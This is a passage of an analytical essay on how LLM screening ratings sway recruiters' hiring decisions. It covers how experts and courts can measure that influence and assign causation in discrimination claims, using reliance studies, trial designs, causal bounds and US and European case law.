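Doctors have shown a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

An explanation can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant, built on Meta's Llama 4, that answered medical questions and cited sources. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

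In 48 cases the physician had started with the right answer and the assistant offered a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the assistant in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source backed it. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgements, not random assignment, determined which cases counted as supported. But the pattern is relevant to summaries, where a doubt about Nadia's leadership is more convincing beside an accurate sentence about her two-year career break, because Paul can confirm the break from her CV.

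Training looks slightly more promising. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that employers use in courses on unconscious bias, before they chose candidates. They favoured candidates who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more than participants who took it afterwards. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so an employer that relies on such a course to show that its recruiters resisted a biased tool would need better evidence.

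### What goes with strong and weak reliance

| Study | Who decided | What they had besides the advice | How far the advice moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Short résumés of equal quality, four minutes | Up to 40 points in a candidate's chance |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians | The question and the cited sources | Gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases |
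| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking staff | Six facts about each applicant | A few points, enough to reverse a gap between the sexes |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge | Police account, lawyers' statements | 5.6 points more agreement |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | Full applications with essays and letters | 0.4 points, possibly none |

The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the pattern to a single condition, but a few explanations are more plausible than others.

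Access to independent information seems to matter most. The judge and the admissions officers had material that the algorithm had not used, so they had their own grounds for disagreeing with it. The résumés in the hiring simulation gave participants no reason to prefer anyone. Paul only skimmed Nadia's CV, which the model had also read, so he had no source of information that the model lacked.

Expertise alone offers less protection than employers tend to assume. Experience made no visible difference in the Washington experiment. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI and did worse than novices with a good one, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Experts can also make too little use of good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although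 the model did well alone.

Time probably affects how readily people follow AI advice, though the evidence is indirect. Older research links automation bias to heavy workloads. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters examined most closely were also the most balanced by sex, but closer scrutiny may not be the cause, because recruiters look hardest at the people they already like.

To correct for bias, people also need to be able to see it. In the Washington experiment, a participant could notice on one screen that the AI had recommended both white men and neither of the others. A recruiter who opens applications one at a time sees each applicant's score, but not the 74 that Nadia would have received as Claire Hughes. Careful recruiters can correct a rating that looks wrong for a particular CV, but a moderate penalty spread over hundreds of applicants doesn't make any single rating look wrong.

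None of these studies covers how an LLM can influence a decision before it is made. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters generally believed that they had the final say, but they also used AI to define job requirements, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise conversations with candidates. Interviews can't measure a causal effect, and recruiters who agree to discuss their use of AI may not be typical. But these interviews suggest that a recruiter can truthfully say he formed his own view even though the model supplied the standard he applied. If an LLM wrote the advertisement that made Nadia's firm insist on "management experience", hiding the rating from Paul would not remove the model's influence.

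### What a court can take from general studies

Courts in chemical and drug cases distinguish *general causation* (whether a substance can cause a disease) from *specific causation* (whether it caused this claimant's disease). The experiments on reliance are good evidence on the first question. They establish that people who have the final say can pass on a tool's bias, so a firm cannot defeat the second link simply by showing that a recruiter made the decision. They also give a court reason to be cautious about a recruiter's sincere statement that he ignored the rating, since people who dismissed the advice as poor still followed it. Dane County shows that a high rate of agreement between a person and a tool proves little unless we know how often the person would have agreed with the tool without seeing its advice.

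Such research can support a claimant's allegations early in a lawsuit and help a judge or jury interpret the evidence about a particular recruiter. The firm can also use it by having an expert describe the admissions experiment.

The research can't answer the second question because it reports only averages. A reliance effect of 10 points may mean that the advice changed only one decision in ten, or equally that it helped 25 people in a hundred and provoked reviewers into rejecting 15 others. The average can't show whether Nadia resembles the applicants who were helped, harmed or unaffected, and nobody saw what Paul would have done with a 74.

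The answer also depends on which study an expert cites. In the hiring simulation, participants passed over about 45 of every 100 qualified men when severe advice disfavoured them, but only about 5 of every 100 when it favoured them. So at least 40 of those 45 rejections, or nearly nine in ten, would not have happened with favourable advice. At the university, officers turned down about 96 of every 100 applicants whichever score they saw, and the net effect of the lower score accounts for fewer than one refusal in 200. Nadia's expert could cite the first study and the firm's expert the second. Both would be citing sound research, but neither study describes Paul.

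In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the plaintiffs' expert, a sociologist, testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to sex bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes determined 0.5% or 95% of its employment decisions. The US Supreme Court held that it could "safely disregard" his evidence. That case was a class action, but an individual claimant who offers only general research should expect the same objection.

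General research was more successful in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins had been refused partnership at her accounting firm, and she called the psychologist Susan Fiske to explain how stereotyping works. Fiske had also read the partners' written comments on Hopkins, including one partner's advice that she take "a course at charm school". The leading opinion described Fiske's testimony as "merely icing on Hopkins' cake". Nadia's main evidence would have to come from the firm's logs, such as how often Paul interviewed people rated 61 and what he did with similar CVs when the rating was higher.

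## Measuring how far the output moved decisions in a particular organisation

A lawyer is likely to look first at the agreement rate in a firm's logs, which is easy to misread as a measure of rubber-stamping. Recruiters and the model read the same CVs, and most readers would reject an applicant who has none of the required experience, so some agreement would occur without the advice. Suppose the recruiters at Nadia's firm reach the result the model advised in 90% of applications. If reviewers who do not see the advice reach the same result in 85% of applications, the advice accounts for only about five of the 90 percentage points.

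Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point about laboratory research in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They left several studies out of their review because those studies measured only things like how often people agreed with an AI, which does not show how its advice influenced them.

Five points can still matter a great deal to some applicants. In this invented example, the firm shows the model's advice for 1,000 applications and hides it for another 1,000 chosen at random. In each set, the model advises rejecting 700 applicants and interviewing 300.

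| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews among the 700 the model advised rejecting | 90 (13%) | 55 (8%) |
| Interviews among the 300 it advised interviewing | 240 (80%) | 255 (85%) |
| Decisions that matched the advice | 850 | 900 |

Without the advice, recruiters would have interviewed 90 of the people the model recommended rejecting. With it, they interviewed 55, so nearly two in five of the 90 lost an interview because of the advice.

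*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar measure. It starts with the share of people who disagree with the AI without its advice, then calculates how much of that disagreement disappears when people see the advice. Here disagreement falls from 15% to 10%, so a third of it disappears. In the Dane County bail trial, the same calculation gives a little under a fifth.

The reliance effect is the difference between the decisions that a favourable and an unfavourable output would produce on the same file. In the table, unfavourable advice lowered the interview rate by five points and favourable advice raised it by five, which suggests an effect of about ten points. But the two figures come from different applicants, so the table does not measure the effect directly, and people with borderline CVs may be more affected than either group.

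### Five designs

The table lists ways an expert can estimate the output's influence on decisions, roughly from strongest to weakest. A careful comparison between offices can still be better evidence than a badly chosen panel.

| Design | Data needed | What has to be true | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output at random | An output for every file, visible on only some of them, and the decisions | Only chance settles which files show the output, and seeing it on some files does not affect decisions on others | The organisation, or an auditor working with it |
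| Have a blind panel decide the files again | The original files without the output, and the original decisions | The panel decides as the original reviewers would have done without advice | An auditor, or a claimant who obtains other applicants' files |
| Compare offices before and after the feature arrived | Dated decisions from offices with and without it | Without the feature, both sets of offices would have changed in the same way | A claimant, if the older records survive |
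| Compare applicants just above and below a cut-off | Exact ratings and decisions | The two groups are alike apart from the side of the line they fall on | A claimant |
| Regression with controls | Ratings, decisions and other facts about each applicant | The records capture everything that swayed both the model and the decider | A claimant |

### Withholding the output

The software rates every application and stores the rating, but hides it from the recruiter for a random half. In Dane County, the case number determined which group a case joined, and prosecutors could not steer cases into one group because only the clerk knew the pending numbers. An employer could use application numbers in the same way.

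The firm would need about 700 files in each half to reliably detect a difference between 85% and 90% agreement, and more if a few recruiters make most of the decisions. It could also show some recruiters the rating without the summary. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, similarly recommends comparing people working alone, people given a prediction, and people given a prediction with its reasons.

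Repeat applicants can spoil the comparison if they are assessed with LLM advice one time and without it another. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in a child-protection trial, *Better Together* (not the recruiting study of the same name). Social workers in a Colorado county decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and could see a risk score for a random half of families. Each family kept its status when a new report came in, so the workers never saw a score for a comparison family during the trial. A firm should likewise keep each applicant in the same group for every job they apply for.

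The workers in Colorado did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions for which they had it. The trial therefore measured the effect of making the score available, and the effect on workers who looked at it was probably somewhat larger. A firm whose recruiters often ignore the ratings panel should report both effects.

The main weakness of withholding ratings is that recruiters remember what they have learned from the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this. A recruiter who has seen two years of ratings may judge CVs by the model's standards even when the rating is hidden, and the comparison would then understate the model's influence. It can also overstate that influence,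 because a recruiter who has lost the habit of judging CVs may decide erratically without the rating.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers as well as the cases. Some reviewers always see the advice, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered dates. This design separates the effects of first seeing the advice, getting used to it and losing it. A firm would need a good number of recruiters to run it, including some who have never used the tool.

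A claimant can't run such a trial on past decisions, and one that the firm starts after she sues will measure recruiters who know that someone is watching. But software companies often try a new feature on some of their users first, so her lawyer should ask in discovery whether the supplier did this with its ratings.

### Using the model's own inconsistency

Random variation in an LLM's ratings can give a claimant something close to a random experiment, if her expert still has access to the same version of the model. The expert runs several thousand past applications through it twenty times each and averages each applicant's ratings. The rating the recruiter saw will sometimes be well above that average and sometimes well below it.

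Only luck separates the applicants whose ratings came out high from those whose ratings came out low. If the recruiters interviewed 22% of the lucky applicants and 17% of the unlucky ones, the five-point difference estimates how far the output moved decisions. The estimate covers the whole output, not just the rating, because the summary written in the same run may also have been more favourable. The method fails if the settings have changed since, or if the tool is so consistent that few ratings came out high or low by chance.

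### A blind panel

A panel of experienced recruiters decides the same applications again without seeing the LLM's output, ideally on a copy of the firm's screen and at its usual pace. Suppose the firm's recruiters interviewed 8% of the applicants the LLM rated below 70, and the panel would have interviewed 14% of them. The estimated effect of the low rating is a drop of six percentage points in the interview rate.

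But the panel may be more generous than the recruiters because its members have no vacancy to fill and know they are taking part in a test. One remedy is to mix in applications the recruiters decided before the firm had the tool. If the panel is three points more generous on those too, subtracting that difference reduces the estimate to three points.

*Beyond AI advice* recorded an acceptance rate of zero for cases where advised people moved away from the AI's recommendation. An expert who borrows this measure should record a negative rate for those cases instead. Small groups move in both directions by chance, so counting only the movements towards the advice tends to inflate the average.

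A claimant can organise a panel if the court lets her expert use the other applicants' files, probably with names and contact details replaced. The panel will be harder to challenge if both sides have agreed on its members.

### Before and after

Suppose one office interviewed 30% of a certain kind of applicant before it had ratings and 22% afterwards, while an office without ratings went from 29% to 27%. The interview rate fell by eight points in the first office and two in the second, so the estimated effect of the ratings is a fall of six points. Statisticians call this estimate a *difference-in-differences*.

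A before-and-after comparison has to look at the kind of applicant the model rates poorly, which means having the model rate the old applications now. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, did this for the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they began receiving risk scores. But among reports that the tool would flag as highest risk, the rate rose from 58% to 71%.

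The researchers had no comparison county, though they knew of no other change at the time. The study gives another reason for caution about the 13 points. A software fault showed workers the wrong score in some cases, and among the reports that should have been flagged, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. The new policy, or what workers learned from using the tool, may have changed how they handled serious cases in general. Workers also had each family's records, where they may have found what the faulty score missed.

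An employer may change other things on the day it introduces LLM advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied Kentucky, where judges already had a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The share of these defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

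The law also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may have ignored until then. Albright estimated that judges had been using them in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation alone still increased lenient decisions for borderline defendants by 30–40%.

The Kentucky result helps date a tool's influence. If the supplier to Nadia's firm added a red "not recommended" label to ratings that recruiters already had, the label may have changed decisions even though the ratings stayed the same. The claimant therefore needs the dates of such updates as well as the date the firm bought the software.

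A firm with only one office can compare people who applied just before and just after the change. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) used this approach with defendants booked around the start of a risk-score policy in a Texas county. The approach is riskier with job applicants, because the job market can shift in a few weeks. For claims about race, the expert can compare the change in outcomes for one racial group with the change for another, then repeat the comparison among people whose scores should not have affected their outcomes. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) did this for a tool that ranks homeless people for services, using the lowest-scoring clients as the comparison group.

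### Just above and below a line

Suppose recruiters treat an LLM rating of 70 as a pass mark, and the firm interviews 12% of applicants rated 69 and 31% of those rated 70. Applicants with these two ratings should be nearly identical in merit, so the jump of 19 percentage points is hard to explain except by the pass mark. This analysis needs only ratings and decisions, so it is often the first that a claimant's expert should try.

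Something besides the recommendation may change at the same line, as it did in Kentucky. Defendants scoring 13 were at moderate risk and got the lenient recommendation, while those scoring 14 were at high risk and got none. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that judges saw the risk category but not the number. After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to release defendants without money bail if they scored just below the line than if they scored just above it. But a gap of 6.5 points had existed before the recommendation was introduced, partly because the risk category changed at 14 and partly because defendants just above the line more often had a felony conviction. Albright subtracted the old gap from the new one and attributed the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation.

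An LLM may give ratings of 65 and 70 far more often than 69, which leaves few people just below a cutoff of 70. The result also describes only people near the cutoff. A jump at 70 shows that Paul's colleagues paid attention to the rating, but it doesn't show whether the rating affected the decision about Nadia, who scored 61.

### Regression with controls

When nothing else is possible, the expert can estimate how the chance of an interview rises with the rating among applicants with the same recorded experience and qualifications. Suppose a rating ten points higher goes with a 12-percentage-point higher chance of an interview, and this difference falls to five percentage points once the expert controls for years of experience and management roles. The remaining difference may be the rating's influence, or it may come from something the records don't hold, such as a well-written covering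 letter that raised the model's rating and also impressed the recruiter. If the estimate shrinks each time the expert adds a control, another control might shrink it further.

Controlling for too many variables can also distort the estimate. If a recruiter scored an applicant after seeing the rating, his score already contains part of the rating's effect, and controlling for it can remove that part from the estimate. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) deals with the equivalent problem in measuring racial gaps, where controlling for the wrong facts can hide a disparity. It controls instead for an estimate of each person's risk, which is what the decision is supposed to depend on. In hiring, that would be an estimate of how well each applicant would do the job, which few employers have.

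A single regression estimate also averages the effect of the advice over all applicants. That effect is probably largest for borderline applicants, so the expert should report results separately for weak, middling and strong CVs.

### What the logs add

A log is most useful when it shows that the recruiter never opened the applicant's file. The LLM's output was then nearly all the information he had about the applicant, unless he already knew them or the list view showed him the essential facts.

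Recruiters may commonly accept AI output with little checking. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" send on the candidates her AI agent had approved. Another said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to check an interview transcript against the AI's summary.

The time a recruiter spends on a file is harder to interpret. A two-page CV takes two or three minutes to read properly, so a recruiter who rejects one after six seconds has not done so. But six seconds is enough to notice that an applicant lacks a required licence, and a file left open for forty minutes may only mean that the recruiter went to lunch. Comparing times across files is more useful. If recruiters spend 20 seconds on applicants rated below 70 and three minutes on the rest, the rating determines who gets a proper reading, even if recruiters sincerely judge what they read. The firm's timings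 from before it had ratings would show whether weak applications always got 20 seconds.

Copied wording shows that the recruiter read and used the summary, but not that he would otherwise have decided differently, since people also copy text to save typing. Copied mistakes are better evidence. If the summary had wrongly said that Nadia had never managed a budget, and Paul's note had repeated the mistake, he could not have got it from her CV. The reason Paul actually gave repeats no phrase or mistake from the summary.

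Override rates have the same weakness as agreement rates. A recruiter who departs from 10% of recommendations may be deferring to the rest or may agree with them. How easily he could depart from them also matters. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* considers human review weak evidence unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. Call workers in Allegheny County declined to investigate about a third of flagged reports, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. An employer that requires a written justification for interviewing anyone rated below 70, but none for rejecting them, makes it easier to follow a low rating.

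### Unequal overriding

When decision-makers override a model's advice, they can create a disparity that the model did not produce, or remove one that it did. In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply.

| | Even-handed model, group A | Even-handed model, group B | Skewed model, group A | Skewed model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises an interview | 40 | 40 | 40 | 28 |
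| Recruiters reject them anyway | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Recruiters interview others against the advice | 10 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Interviewed | 46 | 34 | 40 | 39 |

With the even-handed model, group B's interview rate is 74% of group A's, below the four-fifths threshold. The recruiters caused the whole difference, so an audit of the model would not have found it. With the skewed model, the recruiters interviewed enough of the group B applicants it had marked down to equalise the overall interview rates. The firm has no gap to explain, but a group B applicant whom the model marked down and the recruiters did not interview may still have an individual claim.

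Kentucky's bail judges widened a racial gap by overriding recommendations, while Allegheny County's child welfare workers narrowed one the same way. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research that found Virginia judges sentencing Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found no change in racial gaps across Virginia as a whole, but Black defendants' sentences grew relatively longer in the courts that used the scores most. A firm-wide figure can similarly hide a widening gap in one office.

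In the Colorado trial, the score seems to have reduced a racial disparity in investigations. When social workers didn't have the score, they investigated Black children with low risk scores much more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when they had it. Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, however.

The usual test compares override rates at the same rating, but it can mislead if the ratings are skewed. Suppose the model takes 12 points off applicants with Bangladeshi names. A Bangladeshi applicant rated 61 is then as strong as an English applicant rated 73, so a recruiter judging independently would override the model in her favour more often than for an English applicant rated 61. Equal override rates would mean that the penalty had carried over in full to the decisions.

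### What the decider says

Paul can give good evidence about his routine, such as the order in which he looks at things, what his manager told him about the ratings, and whether anyone questions him when he departs from them. He is a much worse witness on whether the 61 influenced him. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

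Recruiters may also mean something different by "deciding". The recruiter who advanced candidates almost blindly told Surati and colleagues that she still felt in control because she was "still the responsible one". A court could easily mistake this honest statement about responsibility for evidence that the output had little effect. Three recruiters in the study withheld details because of company policy.

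Some influences are awkward to admit, even for someone who notices them. Albright suggests that Kentucky's recommendations influenced judges partly because a judge who followed one would not bear all the blame if the defendant committed a crime. A recruiter may likewise reject a candidate who scored 61, whatever he thinks of the CV, because nobody will criticise him for it. Nadia's lawyer can ask the recruiter what would have happened to him if he had interviewed her and she had done badly.

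The lawyer should ask Paul to describe his routine before showing him the logs. If he says he reads every CV, and the logs show that he opened one in five of those rated below 70, his claim that he would have rejected Nadia anyway becomes much less convincing. An admission such as "I don't really look below 70" is stronger evidence than either claim, because it describes what he does and he has no reason to invent it.

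## Combining the evidence into a finding for a group or a person

In this invented example, an expert has measured both links at a large American employer. Over a year, 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people applied for its jobs, and the two groups were equally qualified. The employer's LLM recommended 30% of the Black applicants and 40% of the white applicants. Recruiters interviewed 80% of the applicants it recommended and 10% of the others, whatever their race.

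| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 300 | 400 |
| Interviewed with a recommendation | 240 | 320 |
| Interviewed without one | 70 | 60 |
| Interviewed in total | 310 | 380 |

The interview rates were therefore 31% and 38%. The expert can get the same seven-point gap by multiplying the two links:

gap in interviews = gap in recommendations × reliance effect

0.07 = 0.10 × 0.70

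A recommendation raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 80%, so Black applicants lose seventy interviews for every hundred recommendations they miss. The resulting gap in interview rates is the gap in recommendation rates multiplied by this 70-point increase. It would be zero if the model had recommended both groups at the same rate or if the recruiters had ignored the model. Binkyte and colleagues would call this product the natural indirect effect of race through the recommendation.

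### When the multiplication goes wrong

An expert can't estimate the 0.7 from the recruiters' records alone, because the recruiters would have made some of the same decisions without the advice. Suppose a trial that hides some recommendations finds that the true effect is 40 points. The recommendations would then explain only four of the seven points, and the expert would have to look for the cause of the other three in how the recruiters themselves treated Black applicants.

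The reliance effect also has to be the one for applicants whose recommendations change because of race. These are probably mostly borderline applicants, for whom reliance may be above average. If the effect were 90 points among them, Black applicants would lose nine interviews per hundred applicants because of the skew, even though the average effect was still 70 points.

Both estimates have margins of error, so their product does too. If the expert knows the gap in recommendations to within about 4 points and the reliance effect to within about 10, the gap in interviews could be between about 4 and 10 points.

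I also assumed that the two groups were equally qualified, which won't be true of any real employer's applicants. Sargeant and Magnusson criticise fairness research for treating any difference in outcomes as discrimination, when the law often accepts decisions that reflect true differences between people. If four of the ten points in the gap came from experience that the job requires, six points would be unjustified, and the recruiters would pass on 4.2 of those.

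### How large the gap is

The employer passes the four-fifths rule on interviews but fails it on recommendations. The recommendation rate for Black applicants is 0.75 times the rate for white applicants, below the threshold of 0.8, but the interview rate is 0.82 times the white rate. Recruiters interviewed a tenth of the people the model had not recommended, which narrowed the gap. A good overall result was no defence in *Teal*, where the test barred people outright.

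A gap can pass the rule and still be unlikely to be due to chance. To test that, the expert divides the gap by its standard error, which gives a z of about 3.3. If race made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in a thousand. With 100 applicants in each group and the same percentages, z would be about 1.0, and chance would produce such a gap about 30% of the time. A small employer's figures may therefore prove nothing even when its tool is just as skewed, and the claimant would have to rely on the audit.

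The EEOC and OPM, the federal personnel agency, are both abandoning the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and OPM has removed references to them from its regulations. Without the rule, claimants can still use the same statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination because, as Ogletree points out, an adverse-impact analysis is a method of measurement and not a separate legal theory.

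The product formula is most useful for meeting the requirement of "robust" causality, which the Office of Legal Counsel now reads into Title VII. The office wants to protect businesses from lawsuits over disparities they did not create. A comparison of 31% with 38% alone doesn't show whether the business created the disparity, but an expert who has measured both links can say how many of the seven percentage points came from the recommendations.

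### One rejected applicant

Marcus is one of the 690 Black applicants whom the recruiters did not interview, and he wants to know whether they rejected him because of his race. The group figures can't settle this, since the recruiters also turned down 620 equally qualified white applicants.

Computer scientists have a measure for his question. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an event would not have happened without a supposed cause, given that both did happen:

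PN = P(Y would have been false if X had been false | X and Y are both true)

For Marcus, X is being Black and Y is rejection, so PN is the chance that he would have got an interview had he been white. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody sees the same person apply as both. But the rates for the two groups limit what it can be. If nothing else affects both X and Y, which the assumption of equal qualifications is meant to secure, the bounds are

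(P(rejected | Black) − P(rejected | white)) / P(rejected | Black) ≤ PN

PN ≤ min(P(rejected | Black), P(interviewed | white)) / P(rejected | Black)

The lower bound is (0.69 − 0.62) / 0.69, or about 10%, and the upper bound is 0.38 / 0.69, or about 55%. If the formula for the lower bound gives a negative number, the lower bound is zero. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or data.

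If all 1,000 Black applicants had been white, 380 would have got interviews instead of 310. So at least 70 of the 690 who were rejected lost out because of race. The number could be as high as 380, but only if all 310 Black applicants who got interviews would have been rejected had they been white, which is hard to believe.

If being Black never helped anybody, the true value is the lower bound, about 10%. This condition, which Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*, is plausible in epidemiology, where few people think smoking prevents anyone's lung cancer. It is less safe to assume for an LLM, since changing the name on a CV can raise one applicant's rating and lower another's.

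American courts have often asked whether a cause at least doubles the risk of the harm. If it does, PN must be at least 50%. If it more than doubles the risk, PN must exceed 50%, which satisfies the civil standard of proof. Tian and Pearl call this test conservative, since PN can exceed 50% even when the risk has not doubled. Race raised Marcus's risk of rejection by a factor of only 1.11.

Rejected applicants can rarely meet the doubling test with group figures, because most applicants for a good job are rejected whatever their race. Suppose an employer interviews 4% of white applicants and 2% of Black ones. Black applicants are half as likely to get an interview, and the employer fails the four-fifths rule badly. But the rejection rates are 96% and 98%, so the chance that a particular rejected Black applicant would have been interviewed if not for race is only between 2% and 4%. A group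 disparity, however severe, is weaker evidence about any one rejection when the job is more selective.

### The missing recommendation

Marcus had no recommendation, and the formulas for the bounds also work when X is the missing recommendation instead of his race. Recruiters rejected 90% of people without a recommendation and 20% of people with one, so the chance that a recommendation would have got him an interview is between 78% and 89%.

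| What would have changed for Marcus? | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Being white would have got him a recommendation | 14% | 57% |
| A recommendation would have got him an interview | 78% | 89% |
| Being white would have got him an interview | 10% | 55% |

He very probably missed out on the interview because the model did not recommend him, but his race probably wasn't the reason for that. The model also did not recommend 600 of the white applicants. His claim is weakest on the first causal link, between his race and the model's output.

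The 78% depends on the same assumption as the 0.7 in the product formula. If applicants without recommendations are weaker overall, recruiters might have interviewed only 40% of them, rather than 80%, even if they had been recommended. The range would then be 33% to 44%, and Marcus could not show that the recommendation probably mattered. The employer's expert should always ask how the 80% was estimated.

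### Narrowing the range with his own file

A counterfactual audit of Marcus's own CV can narrow the range, because it tests the same case under both conditions, which epidemiologists cannot do. If the model recommends him in 96% of runs under white names and 3% under Black names, the first link is close to certain for him. The chance that he lost the interview because of his race then rises to nearly the 78% to 89% in the table, which would satisfy a but-for test. If the model never recommends him under any name, the chance falls to about zero, and he should probably not sue over the tool.

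Auditing everyone's CVs can also remove the need for the doubtful assumption that being Black never helps. Suppose an audit of the 1,000 Black applicants' files shows that the model withholds a recommendation from 120 people because of their names and recommends 20 others because of theirs. The net loss is still 100. If recruiters rely on the model equally for all these people, the chance that a randomly chosen rejected Black applicant lost an interview because of race is between 12% and 14%, instead of between 10% and 55%.

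Other facts about an applicant can help when nobody can rerun the model. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses such facts to derive narrower bounds, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how even partial knowledge of which variables affect which can tighten them. Suppose 200 people in each group have managed a team. The model recommends 90% of the white managers, 40% of the Black managers, and 27.5% of everyone else in both groups. It still recommends 400 white and 300 Black applicants in total, but the seventy Black applicants who lost interviews are now all managers. Recruiters rejected 124 Black managers, so a rejected Black manager has at least a 56% chance of having lost the interview because of race.

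The expert should choose the subgroup before looking at the results and base it on something the job requires.

### Presumptions for the members of a group

A court can be nearly sure that the skew deprived Black applicants of dozens of interviews without knowing which applicants lost them. This uncertainty matters a great deal when the court has to decide whom to pay, but not much if the claimants want an order to stop using the tool.

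The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977). Eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, and the government proved that discrimination was the company's standard practice. The Court held that this proof justified a presumption in favour of each rejected minority applicant. The company then had to show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting that person. If the same rule applied to Marcus, he would not need to raise his 10% above 50%. The employer would have to produce evidence about him, such as a blind panel's decision to reject him after seeing his CV with a favourable recommendation.

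*Teamsters* covers intentional discrimination, so claimants would first need to prove that the employer meant to disadvantage Black applicants, or perhaps knew of the skew and wanted it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistical disparities can be one piece of evidence of a "pattern or practice" of intentional discrimination, so this route is available even under its narrow view of Title VII. But the route is mainly for the government and for class actions. In *Chin v. Port Authority* (2012), the Second Circuit held that private claimants suing outside a class can't use it.

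Disparate impact claims have a similar process. In *Robinson v. Metro-North Commuter Railroad* (2001), Black railway employees challenged discipline and promotion practices, and the Second Circuit explained how a court should award individual relief if they won. Each class member would have to show that the practice had adversely affected him, and the employer could then try to prove that it had a legitimate reason for its decision about him. Applicants whom the model had refused to recommend could probably use the logs to show that it had adversely affected them, but the 60 Black applicants whom recruiters rejected despite a recommendation could not.

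In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's plan to try a sample of the women's claims and use the success rate to calculate back pay for everyone else. It called this "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to raise its defences against each woman individually. An expert therefore can't simply multiply 690 rejections by 10% and ask the court to divide the back pay among everyone rejected, at least if the employer wants to contest each claim.

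### Motivating factors and lost chances

Title VII's motivating-factor test suits the facts better than a but-for test, if Marcus can overcome the problem of motive. If an audit showed that the model takes a few points off nearly every CV with a Black name, race would have played a part in his rating, even if it probably didn't change the result. The employer could avoid paying damages only by proving that it would have rejected him anyway. Based on group figures, the chance that it would have is between 45% and 90%, so the employer might succeed. If his own CV gets a recommendation only under white names, that chance is between 11% and 22%, and the employer would need other evidence.

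A court could instead compensate him for the chance he lost. Suppose one interview in five leads to a job, and the job would have paid Marcus $50,000 more than the work he found. If there is a 10% chance that he lost the interview because of his race, his loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × $50,000, or $1,000. If the audit of his own CV raises that chance to 78%, his loss is $7,800. An all-or-nothing rule would give him nothing in the first case. In the second, it might give him nothing for lost wages, because an interview leads to a job only one time in five.

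The Seventh Circuit approved damages of this kind in *Bishop v. Gainer* (2001), a suit by white state police officers in Illinois who had lost promotions under a system that favoured women and minorities. American courts have not generally adopted the idea, and I expect employers to argue that it only puts a value on a loss after the claimant has proved discrimination in his own case. They would have a point, because in *Bishop* the system had plainly treated the officers worse, and the uncertainty was about who would have won the promotions.

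European law is more generous to claimants on this point. British tribunals regularly reduce an award by the chance that the claimant would have failed anyway. In *Draehmpaehl v Urania Immobilienservice* (1997), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant can claim compensation for discrimination in the hiring process even if he would not have got the job. National law may cap his award at three months' salary, but only if the employer proves that the applicant would have been rejected anyway.

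### Compared with what?

So far the comparison has been between Marcus and a white applicant facing the same model and recruiters. The employer may prefer a comparison with what would have happened without the model, particularly if its recruiters have a bad record. These invented figures show several alternatives, each with 690 interviews in total.

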